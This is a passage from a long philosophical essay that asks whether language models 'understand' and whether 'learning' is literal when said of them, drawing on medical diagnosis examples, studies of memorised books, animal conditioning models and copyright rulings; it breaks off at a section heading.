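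Queloz and Beckmann propose that the concept of understanding developed to solve this problem. According to their Proxy Hypothesis, people look for understanding because it is a sign of robust competence and they can check for it quickly. A driver may know that she should pull over when the temperature gauge reaches the red. A mechanic also knows that fluid carries heat from the engine to the radiator, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. Both would stop the car, so years of watching them drive might not reveal the difference. Asking them why an engine with plenty of coolant still overheats can reveal it, because only the mechanic has an answer.

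On this account, the concept helps people decide whom to trust in new cases and whom to learn from. The mechanic's explanation is useful for both, since it shows that she knows how the engine works and passes on some of that knowledge. But robust competence can have other bases. Achilles won his fights largely through strength and reflexes, and people could rely on him without hearing him explain how he fought. This is one reason Queloz and Beckmann, unlike the philosophers Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus, don't equate understanding with competence.

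The hypothesis is hard to test as history because nobody can observe how the concept arose, but there is some evidence about how people use it now. In experiments published in 2016, Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo found that people require more explanatory depth to say that someone "understands" something than to say that someone "knows" it. This tendency correlated with their willingness to defer to the person as an expert. These findings fit the hypothesis, though it covers only some uses of the word. People also say "I understand" to comfort a grieving friend, without claiming that they can handle new cases.

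### The doctor who avoids the word

If the concept does this job, a person who gives it up should have trouble deciding whom or what to trust. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the same two philosophers argue that deflationists do have this trouble. They call this the reintroduction argument.

Suppose the doctor takes the deflationist's advice. Her next patient has a stiff neck and an aversion to light but no fever, and takes steroids for arthritis. The model again suggests meningitis. She can accurately describe the model as a function from text to probabilities, but this doesn't help her, because the same description would apply if the diagnosis were absurd. She needs something that distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

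She first looks at benchmark scores. But a model that relied on shortcuts in the test could also get 95%, so she needs to know whether its success will carry over to her patient.

The doctor then looks for the model's record on similar past cases, and has to decide which ones count as similar. Steroids can suppress a fever. If the patient has meningitis, the relevant comparison is with other infected people whose drugs hid their symptoms. If the patient has a migraine instead, the steroids may not matter at all. The doctor would have to know which features of a case matter to the disease, which is partly what she was asking the model.

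So she turns to the process that produced the answer. She still avoids the word "understand", but each question she might ask about it corresponds to an account of understanding that philosophers have proposed.

| What the doctor asks about the model | The matching account of understanding |
|---|---|
| Does its diagnosis depend on the things that would change the disease? | Grasping causes |
| Does it still succeed when the wording changes or the case is unusual? | Having command of the reasons why something is so |
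| Does the diagnosis fit what it says about complications and treatment? | Seeing how things connect |
| Has it found a rule behind its many cases? | Unifying them |

She might sum up her questions by asking whether the model's pattern-matching tracks the structure of the disease. Although this sounds like a statistical question, she asks it for the same reason she would ask whether a colleague understood the case, and a yes to either question would lead her to trust the diagnosis of an unusual patient. *A Polyphonic Conception* concludes that a deflationist who gets this far has "effectively conceded the debate".

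### How much the argument establishes

The step about similar cases is weaker than it looks. The doctor doesn't have to know the disease to choose a comparison group, because she can collect past patients who share the features she can observe, such as a stiff neck, no fever and steroid use. But she soon runs out of patients who match. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a million combinations, so she has to ignore most of the facts and needs some reason to think they don't matter. Her problem is a shortage of data, not strictly circular reasoning. With enough records, or with a common illness, she might manage without knowing anything about causes.

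Doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and the philosopher Alex John London has used such examples to argue that doctors can rely on an accurate AI system without being able to explain it. Trust in a new case requires that something persist from the old ones, but a person can have good evidence that something persists without knowing what it is. However, aspirin does much the same thing in most bodies, while people ask a language model about almost anything. A good record is therefore enough for a narrow and stable task, but it becomes less helpful as the cases grow more varied.

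There is evidence that doctors find it hard to decide when to trust a model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did only 2 percentage points better at diagnostic reasoning than doctors with the usual resources, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4 alone did 16 points better than the doctors with the usual resources. In a later trial on the same cases, the doctor and the model each assessed the patient independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using the usual resources. This result gives some support to the view that the question about understanding is a distraction, since the new procedure helped without anyone having to settle what GPT-4 understood.

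A deflationist can also accept the whole argument without using the word "understanding". She can say that some models track the structure of a disease and others don't, and that she trusts only the first kind, but that she sees no reason to call this understanding. If she and her opponent then agree about every model, the test of banning the disputed term implies that they disagree only about a word. *A Polyphonic Conception* comes close to saying this itself when it describes her as having reintroduced understanding "in all but name".

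There may be a good reason to avoid saying that a language model "understands" something. When people say that a colleague understands something, they expect her to be able to explain it, apply it and spot mistakes in it, because in humans these abilities usually go together. They go together less reliably in language models. In a 2025 study, Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when given a poem to complete whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. A teacher who heard that explanation from a pupil would expect the pupil to complete the poem correctly. Saying that the model "tracks the structure of rhyme" doesn't create that expectation, so it might be the safer phrase.

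The best reply is that doctors compare a model's opinion with a colleague's and need one word for what they are comparing. A hospital could teach its staff a technical phrase, but if they used it to decide whom to trust, it would probably soon carry the same expectations as "understands". The deflationist might avoid some mistakes by changing the word, but she would still have to warn people against the assumption behind them, that abilities found together in people will be found together in models. So the reintroduction argument shows that people need the distinction, but it gives only a weak reason to keep the word.

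### Whether restating it changes the subject

*A Polyphonic Conception* doesn't recommend using the word as it stands. It says that some of the inferences people draw from "understands" should stay, others should go, and new ones should connect the word with what researchers can find inside a model. On its definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when three things are true:

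- the model contains internal machinery that matches the parts of the subject that matter for the task;
- the case has activated this machinery correctly;
- the machinery controls what the model says or does.

The machinery may be several mechanisms working together, none of which would be enough alone, and it need not be the same every time. The definition drops the assumption, suggested by the human case, that all the abilities related to understanding come from a single source.

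Restating the question makes it possible to distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's internal machinery is, and hold is how reliably the model uses that machinery to determine its answer. Suppose two models each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly. One has a detailed representation of how infections produce symptoms, but an irrelevant phrase in the notes sometimes keeps it from using that representation. The other applies a crude rule every time. The first might improve with more room to reason before it answers, while the second would have to learn more medicine. A yes-or-no answer to "Does it understand?" would hide this difference.

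But restating the question may leave the person who asked it unsatisfied. In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar complaint about Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Likewise, a person who wants to know whether a chatbot really understands her may find that an account of its internal machinery answers a different question.

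People have often changed a concept without changing the subject. "Atom" comes from a Greek word meaning "uncuttable", but physicists kept the word after they split atoms because it still referred to what chemists were studying. A defender of the new definition can say that "understanding" likewise still refers to the same subject, as long as people can still use the word to decide what to trust in new cases.

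That reply works for the doctor, whose problem was trust. It works less well for the other use in the Proxy Hypothesis, finding someone to learn from. Queloz and Beckmann think that people value simple principles partly because they have to show their understanding to others and teach it. A system trained only to predict well doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which is accurate but too complicated to pass on. A doctor might rightly trust such a system and learn nothing from it. Conversely, a child could learn to carry the one from a model's clear explanation, even if the model does its own sums another way. People could use the concept to identify experts who were usually worth both trusting and learning from, but whether to trust a model and whether to learn from it may need to be separate questions.

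The reply doesn't work at all for someone who wanted to know whether the model has experiences. The new definition is a version of the mechanistic sense of understanding, and a model could meet it whether or not it has experiences. For this person the subject has changed, and it would be better to tell her so than to say that science has answered her question.

### Several modes, or an examination

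Mitchell and Krakauer restate the question another way, suggesting that there may be several modes of understanding and that AI has added "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts". The human mode, as they describe it, needs little data and produces simple models with clear causes, while language models draw on statistical correlations at a scale no person could manage. They say that this could count as a new, non-human form of understanding if it supports the same abilities. They expected language models to do best on problems where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where there is little knowledge and strong causal structure.

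Recent results have weakened that division of labour. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in 2025 Deep Think, a development of Google's Gemini model, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, so a system can't simply look up the answers. In 2026 OpenAI claimed that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, though Beisbart notes that this is still disputed. But the idea of several modes of understanding doesn't depend on which problems suit which mode. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify what makes them all modes of *understanding*, and without some common feature, any successful machine could count as understanding. One candidate, from the Proxy Hypothesis, is an internal organisation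 that supports success in new cases. By that standard, tide-predicting machines would have very little understanding, if any.

The computer scientists Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham would rather not look inside at all. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding a subject as answering questions about it well. They specify a set of questions, a rule for drawing them at random, and a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for each answer. An answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous, and "I don't know" is sometimes the best answer available. With the sort of thresholds they suggest, a system understands the subject if

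$$\mathbb{E}[S] \ge 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(S = 0) \le 0.0005.$$

The system must score at least 0.7 on average and almost never give a ridiculous answer. A system that just met the second requirement would have about a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without one. People judge one another in a similar way. A student may understand arithmetic despite getting a quarter of the answers slightly wrong, but probably doesn't if they occasionally say that two plus two is a colour.

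The test needs many questions because the threshold is so low. If a system gives ridiculous answers at a rate $r$, the probability that it gives none in $n$ independent questions is $(1-r)^n$. To be 95% confident that $r$ is no more than 0.0005, an examiner needs $0.9995^n \le 0.05$, which means about 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. At their figure of $10 for a person to assess each answer, the test would cost $100,000, and the examiner would have to pay again after every retraining.

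Explanations can shorten the test. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the system states the procedure it uses to multiply. If the procedure is correct, the examiner can ask only about literature. Each literature question can then replace about four from the original mixture in estimating the average score. But this assumes that the system always uses the procedure it describes, and GPT-4o's poem shows how badly that assumption can fail. The assumption is safer when the explanation is a program that the system then runs, because the program itself produces the answers.

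Even a perfect test result would tell the doctor less than she needs, because the guarantee covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, and her one patient may be unlike any of them. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system expects thousands of patients and can test the system on cases like theirs. The hospital cares mostly about how often the system will be right and how often it will be absurd, so the behavioural sense of understanding may be all it needs. The doctor has more use for the mechanistic sense, at least if someone can tell her what happened inside the model in this case.

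### A conference that tests its authors

In 2026, theoretical computer scientists had to decide how much they cared about understanding in people. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the field's leading conferences. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors having to understand the problem or why anyone cares about it. The computer scientist Uriel Feige had already observed that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as the work at major conferences, was becoming more common. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026), he thought that conferences should re-examine their role as a result.

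The 2027 conference therefore limits each author to five papers, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and requires a 20- to 30-minute video about each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but a human author must give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper because its talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

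That last rule would make little sense if the committee cared only about results, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who presents it, and a reviewer can check it without meeting the author. But the committee also wants people to learn about new work at the conference, and it worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. The Proxy Hypothesis separates trusting someone from learning from them, and in this case a mathematician can trust the theorem but have nothing to learn from the person who submitted it.

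The example is limited as evidence because the committee was also trying to control numbers. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and the public list of STOC submissions reached 1,665. A compulsory video discourages careless submissions whether or not it tests anything. A deflationist could add that the committee needed only to test behaviour, namely whether the author can give a good talk. But an author could learn a script written by a model, and the instructions make it fairly clear that the committee doesn't want this. It wants the talk to be evidence of something in the author that would also produce good answers to new questions. A recorded video is a rather weak test of that, since reviewers can't interrupt it.

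The committee is checking how well the author understands how the parts of the argument depend on one another, which is the mechanistic sense of the word applied to a person. It is not checking for experience, since an author who recites a script is as conscious as one who invented the proof.

### Responsibility, moral status and self-image

STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission, however much of the work a model did. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives a philosophical reason for leaving responsibility with people. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments. A person who lies can answer for the lie, but someone who knocks over a vase during an epileptic seizure hasn't acted in the relevant sense. Taking on a commitment, he says,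 requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to recognise an action as one's own. He thinks language models have neither, and that sampling a word from a probability distribution is not a choice. On his account, responsibility therefore stays with the people and institutions that build and use the models.

The point about sampling is sound, since a roulette wheel also produces unpredictable results without choosing them. The rest of the case against models is weaker. Keshet infers largely from the training objective that models have no grasp of meaning, which looks like the redescription fallacy. He also writes that "Sampling is not used during training", which is true of the first stage but not of reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own sampled attempts. His conclusion about who is responsible may still hold despite these mistakes, because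 it doesn't depend on what models understand.

Keshet's sense of understanding is therefore more demanding than the behavioural and mechanistic ones, because it requires original intentionality and ownership of what one says. Whether a model understands in the mechanistic sense still affects how much blame *people* deserve. If the doctor's patient comes to harm, investigators will want to know whether the doctor had good reason to rely on the model for a case of that kind, and the answer may depend partly on what went on inside the model.

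Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that people could wrong it. The conscious sense of understanding is the important one for moral status, and perhaps only the part of it that concerns experience. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was not whether they could reason or talk but whether they could suffer. A newborn baby matters a great deal even though it understands almost nothing. A model might understand tax law in the mechanistic sense and have no more moral status than a calculator, or it might understand very little and still be able to suffer.

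*Six misconceptions about large language models* advises people not to treat a fluent style as evidence of moral standing, and regards "AI rights" as a premature subject. The advice about fluency is good, because developers train models to sound like someone in particular. But this doesn't show that models lack experience, since fluency is poor evidence in either direction. Understanding may also matter indirectly to moral standing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that a being with plans and preferences could count morally even if it felt nothing. If he is right, it matters whether a model has states that are about a future it prefers, which is a question about intentionality as well as mechanism.

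The answer may also affect how people see themselves. In *LLMorphism*, the psychologist Capraro (2026) uses the title term for "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". Capraro suggests that the belief might spread in two ways. People may notice that models talk like humans and infer that humans think like models. They may also find words such as "prompt", "training data" and "hallucination" convenient for describing their own minds. Nobody has yet measured how common the belief is, and Capraro presents its effects as hypotheses.

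The inference is about mechanisms, so it relies on the mechanistic sense, and it is invalid because two systems can produce the same sentences in different ways. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and objects only to treating these similarities as a complete account of human thought. The STOC committee avoided a version of this mistake when it refused to take a finished paper as proof that its authors understood it.

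Capraro's most concrete worry is about medicine. Doctors learn a good deal from how patients look and move, and Capraro thinks a clinician who comes to see people mainly as producers of text may give too much weight to what they say. An anxious patient, or one who speaks the doctor's language badly, might then seem confused when she is only struggling for words. The clinician might also miss a stiff neck in a patient who types a calm, orderly account of her symptoms.

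## Is "learning" a metaphor when said of a model?

Capraro worries about people who describe their own minds in words taken from language models. But most of the borrowing has gone the other way. Programmers took "training", "memory" and "learning" from the words used for people and animals. Even critics who deny that models understand anything usually say that models learn.

Some critics now think they shouldn't even say that a model "learns." In their view, a company copies a huge amount of text and runs a program that adjusts numbers to fit it, and calling this "learning" gives people a false picture. Others think that anyone who calls "learning" a mere metaphor here is mistaken about learning, because animals also learn by adjusting connections to reduce errors.

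### Metaphor, redefinition and literal use

A journalist who writes that the markets are nervous is using a metaphor. The sentence is literally false, but readers know which resemblance the journalist has in mind. A physicist who says that a person does no work on a heavy suitcase by holding it still is using a technical sense of "work". Physicists redefined the word as force multiplied by distance moved, so the sentence is true however tired the person gets. A zoologist who says that bats hear sounds too high for people is using "hear" in its ordinary literal sense, even though people learned the word by applying it to one another.

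These uses allow different inferences. When a word is redefined, we can infer only what follows from the new definition. Holding a suitcase still is not work as physics defines it, but it doesn't follow that holding it is restful.

The best-known redefinition of "learning" comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. A program learns from experience E if E improves its performance on some tasks T, as measured by P. In one of his examples, T is playing draughts, P is the share of games won, and E is games the program plays against itself. Language models plainly learn in this sense if T is predicting the next token, P is accuracy on unseen text, and E is the training text.

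The definition is very broad, however. Tom Mitchell himself points out that an ordinary database would meet it, because the database answers queries better after users add entries. He adopts the definition anyway, without worrying about whether it matches everyday usage. That is reasonable in a textbook, but it means a program can "learn" a book in the technical sense by storing a copy of it.

### Wishful mnemonics

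In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes him as saying that a researcher who does this is, "until proven innocent", merely begging the question. He suggested naming the code G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

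"Learning" does fairly well on this test. Suppose someone calls the training procedure G0034 and says only that it takes in examples, changes the network a little after each batch, and leaves the network better at handling new examples. Many people would say without prompting that this sounds like learning, but far fewer would say it sounds like understanding.

Most polysemous words (words with several related senses) are harmless, but *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) objects to terms that are used in a narrow technical sense and a rich human sense at once. A speaker can benefit from the human sense and retreat to the technical one when challenged. One of the paper's examples is "hallucination", which suggests a mind misperceiving the world but which a researcher can always redefine as a kind of output error. The paper calls this practice "glosslighting"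 and holds that speakers don't have to intend it, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and companies benefit from it.

An argument can shift between the technical and human senses of "learning". Alex Reisner's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (The Atlantic, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defending a "right to learn" from books and articles, "like a human can". If someone objects that a network is not a pupil, a defender can reply that engineers mean only that its performance improves with data. The network does learn in that sense, but the claim to a right depends on the comparison with a human reader, which the technical sense doesn't support.

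Some critics also object to the grammar. Freire, Nahon and colleagues suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that active verbs encourage readers to see the subject of a sentence as an agent. "The model learned from the novel", for example, leaves out the company that copied the novel and adjusted a network to predict it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, who work for a privacy organisation, list learning among the human actions that people wrongly ascribe to generative AI in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026). They think that such talk helps large companies control the debate over regulation.

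Finding a better word than "learning" is difficult. LaCroix and colleagues offer a glossary of plain replacements, in which "learning" becomes "Parameter updates or inference-time adaptation". But in other entries they still write of a "learned function", of "learned representations" and of patterns that a model learned during training. Their replacement also omits the improvement that "learning" implies. A program that changed the weights at random would be updating parameters, but it would make the network worse.

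"Parameter updates" also explains no more than "learning" does. It describes each step of training exactly, but not the combined effect of the steps. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even engineers with full access to a network don't fully understand how its weights develop during training, partly because small differences at the start can lead to very different results.

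### How much text models store

Reisner objects to the word "learning" on factual grounds. He argues that models store information and access it rather than absorbing it as a human mind does, and that the AI industry depends on "a shaky metaphor". In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from." Researchers have shown that this is false for some books.

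In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale reported how much of thirteen books they could recover from four commercial models, none of which is a current model. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

An earlier study by Cooper and colleagues found that a single model can store much more of one book than of another. They counted a passage of 50 tokens as memorised if the model would reproduce it word for word at least half the time. This requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token, since $0.986^{50} \approx 0.5$. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

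A model can't hold all its training text in this way. John Morris and colleagues, whose research Millière and Buckner cite, put the limit at about 3.6 bits per weight. That figure comes from much smaller models, but if it holds for a model with 70 billion weights, the model could store about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even if software could compress that text to a tenth of its size, the model could store only about 1/200 of it.

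Reisner thinks "lossy compression" is a more accurate term than "learning". Training and compression are mathematically connected. Someone who knows a model's probabilities can encode a text so that a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. "Meningitis" takes 0.74 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.60, and 6.64 bits if the model gave it 0.01. This length is the training loss in different units, so reducing the loss is the same as shortening the code.

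But recovering the original text requires both the model and the code. The model alone is enough only for passages where nearly every token has a probability close to 1, so that almost no code is needed. Large parts of *Harry Potter* seem to be like this, but almost none of *Sandman Slim* is. An MP3 file, by contrast, contains a recognisable version of the whole song. The legal scholar Matthew Sag makes a similar point in *The Fallacy of Compression*. He thinks "compression", "abstraction" and "learning" are equally valid labels for what happens in training, but that "compression" misleads people who think of MP3s and JPEGs, because those formats discard the same kinds of detail from every file. Reisner also describes a language model as essentially a huge database of contexts and likely next tokens, a description that fits an n-gram model much better than a neural network.

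It is also odd to treat compression as the opposite of learning. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* presents research that treats language-model training as both. People compress too. A reader who finishes a novel usually remembers the plot and a few phrases and forgets the rest.

Memorisation is also compatible with learning in the everyday sense. Children learn poems by heart, and actors learn their lines, so memorising a chapter is a poor reason to deny that a model learned it. But it does give us strong grounds to reject any inference from "it learned from the book" to "it kept no copy", which neither the everyday sense nor Tom Mitchell's technical sense supports. To this extent Reisner is right about how companies have used the word, even if he is wrong that memorisation shows the word to be false.

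### Fruit flies that decide

The philosopher Carrie Figdor gives the most developed argument for taking such words literally. In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, she considers what biologists mean when they say that fruit flies decide or that bacteria anticipate. She argues that these descriptions are often literally true, and that many readers take them as figures of speech because they treat the human case as the standard.

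Figdor's argument relies on mathematical models that scientists developed for one kind of creature and then found to fit another. In the 1970s psychologists explained simple human decisions by supposing that noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. This explains why people are slower and make more mistakes when two options are nearly alike. In 2014 biologists in Oxford found the same pattern in fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour, and the same kind of model fitted the flies' behaviour. Figdor thinks that if a model explains what deciding is in people and also fits the flies, we should say that the flies decide. Similarly, people knew of only one moon before Galileo observed Jupiter, but astronomers who later spoke of Jupiter's moons were using the word literally, because they had found more of the same kind of thing.

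Figdor's cases are mostly living things and their parts, such as neurons. But if shared mathematics can justify using a word literally, "learning" is a good candidate for literal use with artificial neural networks.

### The rule for dogs and the rule for networks

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal comes to expect one event after another, as Pavlov's dogs came to expect food after a signal. After each trial, the strength $V$ of the expectation changes by

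$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the target set by what actually happens, $V_{\text{total}}$ is the combined strength of all the signals present, and $\alpha$ is the rate of learning. With one bell, a rate of 0.2 and a target of 1 because food always follows, the first three trials go like this:

| Trial | Strength before | Error | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
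| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | +0.13 | 0.49 |

The error is what remains to be learned, so the dog learns a lot from the first surprise and less each time.

The error signal in training a language model has the same form. In the meningitis example the gap was 0.40, the same as for a dog whose expectation is 0.60. In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild quotes Rescorla, who wrote in 1988 that the simple rule for training networks was "virtually identical" to his own.

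A cold drink that closes a fifth of the gap to room temperature every ten minutes also follows the arithmetic in the table, but it isn't learning. Matching numbers are not enough to show learning. Unlike the drink, the dog and the network make predictions. Their error is the difference between a prediction and what happened, and correcting it improves later predictions.

The rule also explains a more surprising result. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock, and then gave them the noise and a light together before the same shock. The rats later showed hardly any fear of the light alone. On Rescorla and Wagner's account, the noise had already brought the total expectation close to 1, so there was almost no error from which the rats could learn about the light. Similarly, if the earlier words already make "meningitis" nearly certain in a network, the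 error is close to zero and the training step changes almost nothing, however informative the other words in the notes may be.

The comparison is limited because Rescorla and Wagner's rule adjusts a few direct links between signals and outcomes, whereas training a language model requires dividing the error among billions of weights in many layers. Backpropagation does this in artificial neural networks, but nobody has shown that brains use it.

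A second connection involves reinforcement. In temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists developed in the 1980s with ideas from animal psychology, a program constantly revises its estimate of the reward still to come. In a simple form, the error at each moment is

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and the two values are estimates of future reward. Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means juice, and the juice is worth 1. The light comes without warning and raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error is +1 at the light. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded just this pattern in neurons that release dopamine. Early in training they fired at the juice, later they fired at the light, and they went quieter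 than normal if the juice failed to come. He, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out the match in 1997. Some neuroscientists have since proposed other explanations of the dopamine signal, and only some methods of training language models use temporal differences.

LaCroix and colleagues mention the same history as an example of metaphor at its best, in which "reward" and "learning" helped two fields without anyone confusing animals with machines. Figdor's argument would make these uses literal. Both sides can accept all the equations and recordings, so they may disagree here only about how much animals and machines must have in common before a word applies literally to both.

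Associationists held that animals and people learn mainly by gradually strengthening and weakening links. For decades, most philosophers and many psychologists thought this mechanism far too weak to produce language or reasoning. Rothschild argues that deep learning has largely removed that objection, because a single method of gradual adjustment in response to errors now produces systems that write, play games and generate images. He argues that AI systems support a modest associationism if they are good models of human learning, but he doesn't claim that they are. He also thinks their success depends on network designs that no associationist had imagined.

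The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton objects that supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer for each example, doesn't happen in nature. He gives the example of squirrels, which don't go to school. Rothschild replies that experience can supply the answer. An animal that predicts the next moment finds out a moment later whether it was right, and a language model's prediction is checked in the same way against the next token in its training text.

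### Where the comparison fails

People who take "learning" literally still have to admit large differences between a model and a child.

- *Amount of data.* A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of thirteen. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens come to perhaps 100,000 times as many.
- *Fixed weights.* Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay the same. If the doctor corrects the model's diagnosis on Monday, it can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation on Tuesday starts from the same weights. Some products save notes and feed them back in, which is more like keeping a diary than like learning from experience.
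- *No choice of what to learn.* A child asks why, gets bored and picks up a different toy. Developers choose a model's data and tasks. In reinforcement learning the model at least generates the attempts from which it learns, but it doesn't choose the problems.

Needing more data than a child makes a model a less efficient learner, but still a learner. The difference does count against using models as evidence about how children learn. The fixed weights are mainly a reason to be careful about tense, since a released model has learned even if it is no longer learning. Similarly, the patient known as H.M., who lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953, had still learned English as a boy. Rothschild makes a related distinction between slow training and the fast processing a finished model uses to work through a problem, and thinks only the training resembles conditioning.

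Choice isn't necessary for learning either. Pavlov's dogs didn't choose what they learned, and neither did the infants who picked out nonsense words from a stream of syllables. But people usually admire learners for qualities that involve choice, such as curiosity and effort, and a speaker who claims a "right to learn" for a model relies on some of that admiration.

Models also differ from people in how they forget. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on one set of sums and then on another, and it quickly lost the first set. People forget too, but a child who learns the two times table doesn't usually lose the one times table. Developers avoid much of this problem by mixing old material with new.

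These differences show that the literal sense of "learning" requires very little, which is why it covers rats, infants and networks. They don't show that the word is a metaphor when said of a model. Saying that a model learned medicine in this sense leaves open whether it understands medicine.

### Schoolchildren in court

In two American copyright cases, judges had to decide how far the comparison between models and human learners holds. US law allows copying without permission if it is "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more lenient if the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

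In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, authors argued that training on their books would lead to a flood of competing works. Judge William Alsup replied that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well". He held that the training was fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he separately considered the pirated books Anthropic had stored in a central library and did not excuse those.

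Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison. He thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that one person could use to generate countless competing books. He still ruled for Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had produced no evidence of it.

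Chhabria's objection doesn't depend on whether "learning" is a metaphor. Even if a model learned to write exactly as a child does, it could produce more novels in an afternoon than a school could in a decade, and that volume is what would hurt the authors' sales.

The US Copyright Office had raised a different problem in a May 2025 report, which concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The Office pointed out that even a human student can't copy every book in a library just because the purpose is to learn from them. If learning doesn't excuse a person's copying, it is hard to see why taking the word literally should help a company.

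In November 2025 a court in Munich held that the lyrics of nine songs were present in the weights of OpenAI's model and that this counted as copying. GEMA, a German organisation that licenses music, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics, which ChatGPT could reproduce closely. Reisner reports that the judge compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because the weights didn't store them. The cases involved different laws, models and evidence, so both decisions could be right.

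Much of this remains open. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims in *Bartz*, and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement sets no precedent about training. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's appeal in the GEMA case was still pending at the end of July, when the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. That ruling was not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), published by the German music site laut.de.

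In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a defunct company that had used material derived from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a search tool. It was the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, urged the New York court hearing the cases against OpenAI not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. In early November, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) still described the fair use question as unsettled.

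### Whether the law needs the word

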